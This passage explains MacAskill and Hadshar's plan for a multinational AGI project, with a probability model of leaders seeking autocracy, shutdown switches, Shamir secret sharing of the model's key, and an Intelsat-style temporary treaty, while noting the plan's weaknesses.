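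He and Hadshar illustrate the benefit with a simple model. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, and $n$ leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them want to is

$$0.2^n$$

If each leader independently has a 20% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that all four leaders in a group would want to be is 0.16%. The difference between one leader and four grows over time. Among ten successive leaders of a single country, there is an 89% chance that at least one would want to be an autocrat. With ten successive groups of four, the chance that all four leaders in at least one group would is under 2%.

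This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent and, more importantly, that the project still needs four of them after it has succeeded. If one member can ignore the others, $n$ falls to one. MacAskill also argues that the median democratic leader is less likely to want dictatorship than one picked at random. But the United States, with 52% of the votes, would always be the median voter, so its president's view would prevail on ordinary decisions.

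The plan has physical protections too. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The members would also split the encrypted model between them. One way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a key $S$ in a curve

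$$f(x) = S + a_1x + \cdots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

and gives each member one point on it. Any $k$ points reveal the curve and therefore the key, but $k-1$ points reveal nothing about it. If $k$ were six, six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock the model. The weakness is that someone normally has to unlock a model to run it. A government that seized an unlocked copy, along with the computers on its own soil, would no longer need the other members' points.

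The treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar favour this because they expect people to understand the problem better by then and to have AI to help them. But the other members would be negotiating the permanent terms when they had least to offer. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, whose permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and ended the American voting majority. Intelsat's other members, however, still owned the ground stations that the satellites needed to reach their countries.
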